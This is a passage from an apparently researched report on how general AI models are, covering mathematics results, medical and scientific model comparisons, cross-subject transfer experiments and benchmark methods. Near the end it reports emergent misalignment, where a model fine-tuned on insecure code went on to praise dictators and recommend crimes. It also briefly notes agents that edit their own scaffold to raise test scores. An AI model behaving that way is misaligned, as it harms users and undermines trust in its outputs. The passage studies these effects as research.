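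It is hard to say how general OpenAI's system was, or what its staff contributed. *Quanta* notes that the company has signed its mathematical papers only as "OpenAI" since the May result. When *Quanta* asked about one of them, a spokesperson said it was the work of everyone at the company. The results also drew on human mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model behind the May result used some far from trivial human work, though he thought no person should get credit for the solution.

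Companies announce successes and mostly don't report failures, so a list of solved problems is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a count by the LessWrong user djbinder, partly avoids this bias by starting with open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them. It finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

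The count doesn't support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than building a theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The count can't show how many of the other 68 problems AI companies tried and failed to solve.

### Is mathematics a special case?

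Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann result should worry people well outside mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making better AI. Yudkowsky adds that sceptics could once say AI was solving famous problems that turned out to be easy. That is harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign.

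Häggström, a mathematician, argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. He also quotes Nate Soares's answer to the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may simply have been easier than people thought. If so, Soares says, much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than people think.

The way the models work offers some support for this. The 2025 olympiad entries wrote sound proofs without a checker to correct them. In research, Lean can reject a faulty proof, but it can't judge whether a half-formed idea is promising. Claude still had to come up with the chain of theta lifts.

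Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

The main reason to expect this is the price and reliability of checking. Suppose a system finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. If a check costs one cent, finding that answer costs about $10. If each check is a training run costing $1 million, it costs about $1 billion. Now suppose a cheap check passes 1 per cent of wrong answers. About ten wrong answers will pass along with the right one, so an answer that passes has only about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Lean's checks are both cheap and reliable, which makes even a very unreliable model useful.

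Yudkowsky's "anything you can definitely test" therefore covers tasks that vary enormously in difficulty. In AI research, it is quick to check whether a change makes a piece of code run faster. It is harder to judge whether a new training method will still help at a much larger scale, because a test is expensive and a single run may mislead.

Good checking isn't enough by itself either, since general models still play chess far below the level of dedicated engines even though chess has good checking too. The gap between mathematics and other subjects may narrow if developers put as much effort into those subjects, but they can't make a clinical trial as quick or as certain as a proof check.

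## Medicine and science: where specialised systems still compete

Few medical questions have answers that a computer can check the way Lean checks a proof, so tests of medical AI rely on exam answers, marking guides or doctors' opinions. In 2026, two studies that used different combinations of these measures reached opposite conclusions about whether general models or specialised tools answer doctors' questions better.

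It doesn't help that people call at least three kinds of system "specialised":

- **A general model with extra training in one field.** Google made MedGemma, for example, by training its general Gemma model further on medical material.
- **A language model that works from curated sources.** OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a reference work that doctors already use.
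- **A model built for data other than text.** Examples include AlphaFold, for protein structures, and the models that forecast the weather.

The categories overlap, since OpenEvidence has also had training on medical literature.

### Two studies of clinical tools

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, published the earlier study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. As Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, they compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 questions from two public tests, MedQA (medical licensing questions) and HealthBench (realistic conversations about health), and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers.

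The general models outscored the specialised medical tools on both exam questions and HealthBench, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where the three general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0 per cent, OpenEvidence 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.

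Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the answers to public tests during training. Oermann's team therefore added 100 questions based on ones that doctors had asked. Three physicians from a pool of 12 graded each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who had no part in the study, told Spichak that this was among its most compelling evidence, but that the grading would favour the general models, which are more fluent and conversational.

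Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026 and reworded them slightly. They then asked 149 practising US physicians to compare pairs of answers on topics in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with the names hidden.

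Their main measure is the win difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0 per cent of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7 per cent, and called the rest about equal. The win difference is therefore about 30 percentage points. The averages against all three rivals, for physicians who saw the answers without citations, were as follows:

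| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

These preferences were mostly mild. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrinks to 9.6 points. The physicians typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, so they can't have looked up much. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, its accuracy score was close to zero instead of strongly negative.

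Both studies have raised questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence says that Oermann's team asked to use its system in a competing in-house product and published the paper after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. In the later study, OpenEvidence sent out the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company. They planned the analysis in advance and carried it out with the systems' names hidden.

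OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2 per cent completed the survey, and they may not be typical. But familiarity with the product explains only part of the result. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account still favoured it on accuracy by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders.

#### Why the results differ

The real questions in the NYU study came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT, and those in the later study came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases. If many doctors do the same, both results could be right.

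That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, the test on which OpenEvidence had trailed badly in the NYU study. This time the physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14.1 points. The general models were mostly newer versions than those in the NYU study, so their age doesn't explain the reversal.

The difference in results may have less to do with the NYU study's use of AI judges than with how the answers were marked. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, although GPT-5.5 rated its own answers notably highly. HealthBench gives points for meeting a fixed list of criteria, whereas the physicians said which of two answers was better.

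Neither study measured whether patients did better. Ghassemi thinks there isn't yet enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

### Does extra training in a field help?

The fairest way to test extra training is to compare a model before and after it. Keng and Sun (2026) did this in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. The original chose the right definition of a medical term in a patient's notes 76.1 per cent of the time and the medical version 74.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked whether a term was jargon, the original scored 58.8 per cent and the medical version 53.1 per cent.

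The medical version had become too likely to classify ordinary terms as technical. On the second task, it gave 368 wrong answers where the original was right, and 367 of them were this kind of error. Keng and Sun could close the gap by changing how much weight the model gave to some of its internal parts, so it hadn't lost the underlying knowledge.

This evidence comes from one small model and one training recipe, but broader tests gave similar results. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from real clinical text, most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because many started from outdated base models and partly because they had learned mainly from research papers, which don't read much like patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that, apart from the larger MedGemma, medical models did no better than several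 general ones. It cautions that the models also differed in age and scale, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

The same caution applies to science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science. A model might have to read a spectrum or a microscope image and work out which conclusions the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent, and the best specialised model scored 29.0.

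All four specialised models come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family, while the general group included the strongest models of late 2026. Han and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size or training. Many mistakes also had little to do with scientific knowledge. For the typical model, about a third of errors came from reading an image imprecisely, such as taking the wrong value from a curve.

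#### The same biology data in two models

One of the four, Intern-S1-Pro, is "specialised" only in a loose sense. It has a trillion parameters and was trained on general material as well as more than 100 kinds of scientific task. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with Biology-Instruction, a narrower model trained on the same core biological data. Across 21 tasks on DNA, RNA and protein sequences, such as predicting a protein's stability, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the narrower model 39.24.

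Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than the narrower model on 17 of the tasks, but two of them account for nearly half of its overall lead. On one, predicting how brightly a protein glows, it scored 78.14 and the narrower model 2.57. The narrower model was far better at identifying families of non-coding RNA, with 63.09 against 34.50. Intern-S1-Pro was also larger and had a more fluently worded version of the data, so its breadth may not explain its lead.

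Two other general models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 10.2 and 12.0 on the same benchmark, at least 27 points below the narrow model that had trained on this kind of data. Training a bigger, broader model on that data then added about 13 points. Here the data seems to have mattered more than whether the model was general or narrow.

The Intern team expected scientific and general examples to interfere with each other in a single model, much as LeCun and his collaborators warn, so they gave each type its own opening instruction to keep them apart.

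### Medical codes and hospital messages

Specialised systems have a clearer advantage when the answer must come from a fixed list. SNOMED CT is a standard catalogue that gives each clinical concept a numeric code. To make a hospital's notes searchable, software has to find each mention of a condition or treatment and attach the right code.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) compares how well systems match terms in hospital discharge summaries to codes in a medical catalogue. Each system's F1 score combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. KIRI, an open-source, dictionary-based system, scored 77.6 per cent. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 61.2 per cent, and about 11 per cent of the codes it produced did not exist. KIRI can't invent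 a code because it only picks from the catalogue, whereas a language model writes each code piece by piece.

A search step that offered the general models five real codes for each term almost eliminated invented codes, but it lowered overall performance, with the best F1 score falling to 22.6 per cent.

The comparison favours the specialised systems in some ways. KIRI had trained on 204 annotated summaries, while the general models had no such training. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells medical language software, and they used a commercial engine to revise the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their own system, which scored 89.9 per cent, and don't treat that score as a fair comparison. Specialisation alone didn't ensure a high score, since Amazon's medical tool scored 22.4 per cent even though it could offer five candidates for each term.

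Very small models can also do well on local tasks. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that learned from one hospital's data to sort patients' requests. It beat a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical model, neither of which had seen that data. The comparison is asymmetric, as the study states, but the task required knowledge of the hospital's administrative rules.

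### Weather and proteins

Weather models such as GraphCast take in measurements like temperature, wind and pressure across the globe, predict their values some hours later, and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey from August, concludes that no language-model agent matches the specialised models at numerical prediction.

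Agents can help after the forecast, for instance by interpreting warnings or working out which authorities should respond. The survey recommends testing such agents with the forecast held fixed. Otherwise, people may mistake a better response for a better forecast.

Protein research has a similar division of labour. Much recent work concerns binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and might become drugs. Purpose-built models have made these much easier to find. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* reports that the BoltzGen model produced tightly binding nanobodies (small antibody fragments) for six of nine targets, with at most 15 attempts per target.

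Structure predictors are also still improving. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) tested how well several of them could identify which 391 of 3,532 designs had actually bound. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, the newer ESMFold2-Fast scored 0.62, and a combination of three newer predictors scored 0.66. AlphaFold 3 had fewer runs per design than the others, which may explain some of the gap.

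#### A general agent that runs narrow models

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then had two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, run whole design projects. Claude received the names of the target proteins, a budget for cloud computing and about 16,000 words of instructions. It then worked without human help on any design decision:

1. Claude researched each target and chose which part of its surface to aim for.
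2. It installed open-source models that generate three-dimensional protein shapes, and ran them.
3. Other narrow models proposed sequences of amino acids that should fold into those shapes.
4. Structure predictors estimated which designs would bind. Claude reworked the most promising ones and scored them again.
5. Claude ranked 30 designs per target, and two outside laboratories made and tested them.

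Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, and 354 of the 1,320 designs bound. For one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

Narrow models designed the sequences. SolubleMPNN generated those for 1,133 of the 1,315 designs with a published history, and other narrow models generated the rest. Claude planned the work, handled the software and chose between methods. People supplied a detailed procedure, refined over test runs, and a generous computing budget of up to $10,000 for a single-target project and $50,000 for a 14-target project. Measuring how much Claude added would require giving human experts the same tools, money and time.

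Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, judges Claude "at least expert-level at orchestrating protein design tools". In contrast, the agents that Kim and Romero (2026) tested on their benchmark, BioDesignBench, usually picked suitable tools but did worse than expert practice because they evaluated designs too shallowly and stopped too early. Forcing them to evaluate more thoroughly helped a lot. The two findings are fairly consistent, since about a third of Anthropic's instructions dealt with checking results and managing sub-agents. Those instructions probably contributed a good deal to Claude's expert-level performance.

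Companies are now building products around this arrangement. *Latent-Y* (2026) describes an agent from Latent Labs that designs antibodies from a written request, and its designs have been tested in the laboratory. NVIDIA packages protein-structure models as tools that agents such as Claude can call. The agent still has to use them correctly. In NVIDIA's own test, one model's confidence in a predicted protein complex was 0.85 with a set of related sequences as input and 0.14 without them.

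### When each kind wins

Whether a specialised system still competes depends mostly on the type of data. General models can't adequately replace a protein or weather model, so they are most useful there for running one and interpreting the results. When the answer must come from a fixed list, a small system trained on enough labelled examples is often more reliable than a general model, and it can't give an answer that isn't on the list. General models do best on open-ended problems, where nobody can say in advance which knowledge will be relevant.

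*PsychiatryBench* shows this split within a single field. MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7 per cent on management plans and 87.7 on sequences of linked questions, while the top general models reached about 96.

Cost can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on some medical images, and that the most expensive model in the comparison cost about 500 times as much to run as MedGemma's smallest version. If that model cost five cents an image, a million images would cost $50,000, compared with $100 for the small one. A hospital that needs help with only one kind of image would have little reason to pay for the larger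 model.

Specialised products aren't always more efficient, though. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of clinical agents, which add a medical scaffold to a language model. The agents were modestly more accurate than the model alone, but in some settings they used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

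Curated sources are most valuable when the user intends to check the answer. In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence led on ease of verification by 26.2 points when physicians saw only the text, and by 59.7 points when they could also see the citations. Much of a clinical tool's advantage might disappear if a general model could cite the same sources, so anyone choosing between them has reason to check whether the general model can.

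Specialised models built on a general one also need regular rebuilding. When a better base model appears, a hospital that has trained its own model must repeat the work, or its model may end up like many of the medical models in *BRIDGE*, which have useful training but an outdated base model.

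## Transfer experiments: training on one subject and testing on others

Leading language models have become better at mathematics, programming, law and medicine over the same few years. This may be because practice in one subject makes a model better at the others, or because developers have had more money to work on each subject separately. Studying the companies' own models can't settle this, because developers train them on many subjects at once and rarely publish the mixture. Researchers have therefore taken smaller open models, trained them on a single subject and tested them on others.

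### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Another copy practised with reinforcement learning, so it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. Each figure below is the average of four tests:

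| Kind of test | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Training by imitation lowered the model's score on conversation and similar tasks by more than half, whereas reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models.

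Some of the apparent transfer is doubtful. About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain on other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the original model had scored 10.7. The same original model scored 54.3 on that test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The lower score was probably due more to how the first team ran the test than to the model's ability to plan.

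Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment and added Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google. These are some of their results:

| Test | Qwen: original | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gemma: original | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
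| Using software tools | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

Imitation again did widespread damage, although it gave Qwen the best mathematics and science scores. Reinforcement learning did much less harm, but its effects depended on the model. Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen worse at using tools but made Gemma better at it.

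Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Let $M$ be the strategies that would work on a new problem, and $S$ the strategies that training on related problems has favoured most. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(M) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(S \cap M)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}$$

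Suppose a model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and mathematics training leaves it using only A and B, in the same ratio as before. The chance that it chooses the right strategy rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, on a new problem where only B works, but falls from 0.2 to zero where only C works. Imitation is riskier because the model keeps only the strategies that the teacher happened to show. If the teacher always used A, the model loses B as well.

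Measurements on Qwen partly fit this account. Across 240 questions, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been either rare before training or new.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) found a similar result within mathematics. It compared training on examples that used the same solution method as the test problems with training on examples that covered the same topic. Training on the same method gave better results in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one experiment and 14.3 in another.

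### Which subjects help which

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found little general benefit from reinforcement learning. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before this training. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had practised and lost 3.2 in the others. Individual results outside the practised subjects ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3, so the average is a poor guide to any one model's results.

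In a controlled test, they also trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each: one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. No copy improved significantly on the other two subjects taken together. Training on mathematics did help with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with the knowledge-heavy questions. In a separate run, a Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

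Transfer is unreliable even between mathematics and programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped models with puzzles but often made them worse at coding. Transfer can also help in one direction but not the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated statistical guarantees instead of relying on plain test scores. It found that training on mathematics helped with database queries, while training on database queries made models slightly worse at mathematics.

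Pre-training may explain some of these differences. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects. For logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which pre-training had covered less, they mostly improved only when trained on the same subject. If this explanation is right, training on one subject brings out abilities the model already had in another, and helps much less where the model had little ability to begin with.

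### Learning from games

Training on games can test transfer between tasks that look very different. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. One small Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games reached only 39.7. A Llama model gained 2.0 points from self-play.

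Other groups report similar effects. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games raised algebra scores by 21.8 per cent, even though the models still did poorly at the games. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *ChessArena* that a model they trained on chess also improved at coding, mathematics and logic.

A model that improves after playing games might have improved just as much after some other kind of practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tested this. They used a language model to invent 26 games, added the three from *SPIRAL*, and had a large Qwen model play all of them against itself while writing out its reasoning. Copies of a smaller model then imitated the large one on equal amounts of different material:

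| What the small model imitated | Average over 13 tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.5 |
| Game moves without the reasoning | 28.8 |
| Reasoning about the three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 |
| Reasoning about mathematics, logic and spatial problems | 60.8 |
| Reasoning about the larger set of games | 62.5 |

Most of the gain seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the reasoning is about. Training on the larger set of games beat training on ordinary problems by only 1.7 points, and with another model, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems did better by 5.8 points. Self-play after the imitation stage added at most 2.8 points on any of the four models Li and colleagues tried.

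The mathematics scores are better evidence of transfer from games. The copy trained on the larger set of games averaged 45.7 on the mathematics tests, compared with 40.6 for the copy trained on ordinary problems, even though 43 per cent of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic needed to score some of the new games helped. But all 13 tests involve reasoning, so they would not have detected any damage to conversation and instruction-following like that which Huan and colleagues found after training by imitation.

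### Gains that come from the answer format

A marking program has to find the answer in a model's text before it can mark it. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a model correctly answered "B" in an ordinary sentence before training. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it gave the same answer inside a box, as is often done with mathematical answers. A marking program that looks only in the box counts this as an improvement.

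Lyu marked answers to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being a model before and after this kind of training. The average gain was 22.5 points with public marking programs but 4.0 points with a program that accepted answers in either place, so 82 per cent of the gain came from a change of format. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The 82 per cent shows how much apparent transfer a marking program can create, but it isn't a correction to published results, because Lyu chose which marking programs to apply to which tests.

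Results from Qwen models need particular caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test before, because it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8 per cent. Most of the transfer experiments above relied heavily on Qwen models, so their gains on older tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

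### Why benchmark scores rise together

People also argue for transfer from the way scores on different benchmarks move together. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to put models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows a technique from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fits a curve of this form:

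$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88 per cent and one 20 points below, 12 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

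The formula gives each model one number for all subjects, so it can only fit well if scores tend to rise together. It can't reveal why they do. Imagine a company whose training has no transfer at all. Every practice set it buys adds one point in the subject it covers and nothing anywhere else. The company's budget grows each year, and it spreads the money fairly evenly:

| Invented model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
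|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Year 2 | 41 | 48 | 47 |
| Year 3 | 63 | 69 | 64 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 88 | 85 |

The mathematics and law scores have a near-perfect correlation of 0.996 because both depend on the company's budget. A statistician who saw only the scores would find a strong common factor and could predict a model's law score from its mathematics score, even without any transfer between the subjects. If the company had never bought law practice, the law scores would all be zero and the other two columns would stay the same. With real transfer, the law scores would have risen anyway. Only an experiment that leaves out some of the training can distinguish these cases.

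Real models can also improve in many subjects at once because of a shared cause, such as a larger pre-training run, which gives a model more text on nearly everything. This is neither transfer between subjects nor separate practice in each one.

A single score also misses some differences. The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both. It extends the index to four kinds of skill.

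### "General, but not that general"

Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks that much of the breadth of today's models comes from laborious work on one field after another. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he accepts that training on the public web made language models far more general than earlier systems. But he says further progress became harder once companies had used most of that text. To improve a model in a corner of finance or healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate data for that field and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for practising a narrow set of tasks.

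Ng compares this with people, who read and practise far less but can adapt to a wider range of tasks. He still expects steady work on each field, combined with models' limited generalisation, to bring rapid progress.

The transfer experiments mostly support Ng's view. Companies pay for a lot of practice material in other fields, which they would have little reason to do if practice in mathematics reliably improved everything else. General models' weakness at chess also fits Ng's view, since developers have probably put little effort into chess.

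The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks that developers could not have prepared for individually. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks, ranging from scientific problems to unfamiliar games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agents could test their work and submit it to a hidden grader, and their average scores kept rising during the run. Agents that made one long attempt did better than agents that restarted several times, so they were using what they had learned and not just getting more tries.

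This shows that models can adapt to new problems, but many of the problems came from fields that developers had prepared them for, especially software and mathematics. *EdgeBench* also left out tasks that depend mainly on vision. Developers had likewise prepared models for the kind of problems in the 2026 informatics olympiad, where two general models got full marks. The specific problems were new to the developers and the models, but the developers knew they would involve programming.

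### Easy questions and consistent answers

General models look least general in vision. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a test made of questions that people can typically answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

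The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

The score for a group is the product of this figure across its four questions. Suppose a model always gets three of them right and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try score is 96 per cent, but its consistency score is 33 per cent. The five best models had an average consistency score of 86 per cent.

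The errors were unevenly spread across questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8 per cent on a single try. It gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent if its mistakes had fallen at random. The rate was higher because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right.

Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More time to reason helped far less with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision. Being good at step-by-step reasoning evidently doesn't make a model much better at seeing what is in a picture. Ng had already said that the way language models convert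 images into a form they can process "still seems like a hack".

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Individuals got 90.8 per cent right on the first question in each group, though nobody tested their consistency. Among the questions the researchers first considered, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

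### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such responses made up 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a wider set of 48.

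The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned more from what the code implied about the person writing it than from the code itself.

Separate training in each subject can't explain why the model praised dictators, because nobody gave it practice at doing so and developers train models not to. The result is some of the clearest evidence that learning carries over between unrelated tasks, although the model transferred a way of behaving rather than a skill.

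Nadaf looked for the cause inside a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and found that it represents the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one in much the same way across medicine, finance, sport and code. When Nadaf blocked that representation throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random part of the model's activity changed nothing. Strengthening the representation in a model with no such fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

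These experiments used only one model, and blocking the representation also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also did not reproduce the difference between insecure code and the security-course version in the model's answers. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related representations in four open models, including ones for sarcasm and deception, and could induce or reduce misalignment by adjusting them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the change spreads because it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad at one thing.

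A narrow system such as a chess network has no behaviour outside its subject for training to change, because it produces only moves and an estimate of the result. Training it on bad moves would make it play bad chess, possibly in every kind of position. It has also never learned from text by honest, careless and malicious people, so it has no general idea of a careless author to apply elsewhere. A language model, by contrast, uses the same weights to write code and to give medical advice, so a company that fine-tunes one on code needs to check its medical advice as well.

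## Agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that repeatedly edit their own scaffold, keep the edits that raise a test score, and finish with much higher scores. The later versions may also be better at making improvements, or they may only have adapted to one test or scored higher by chance.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

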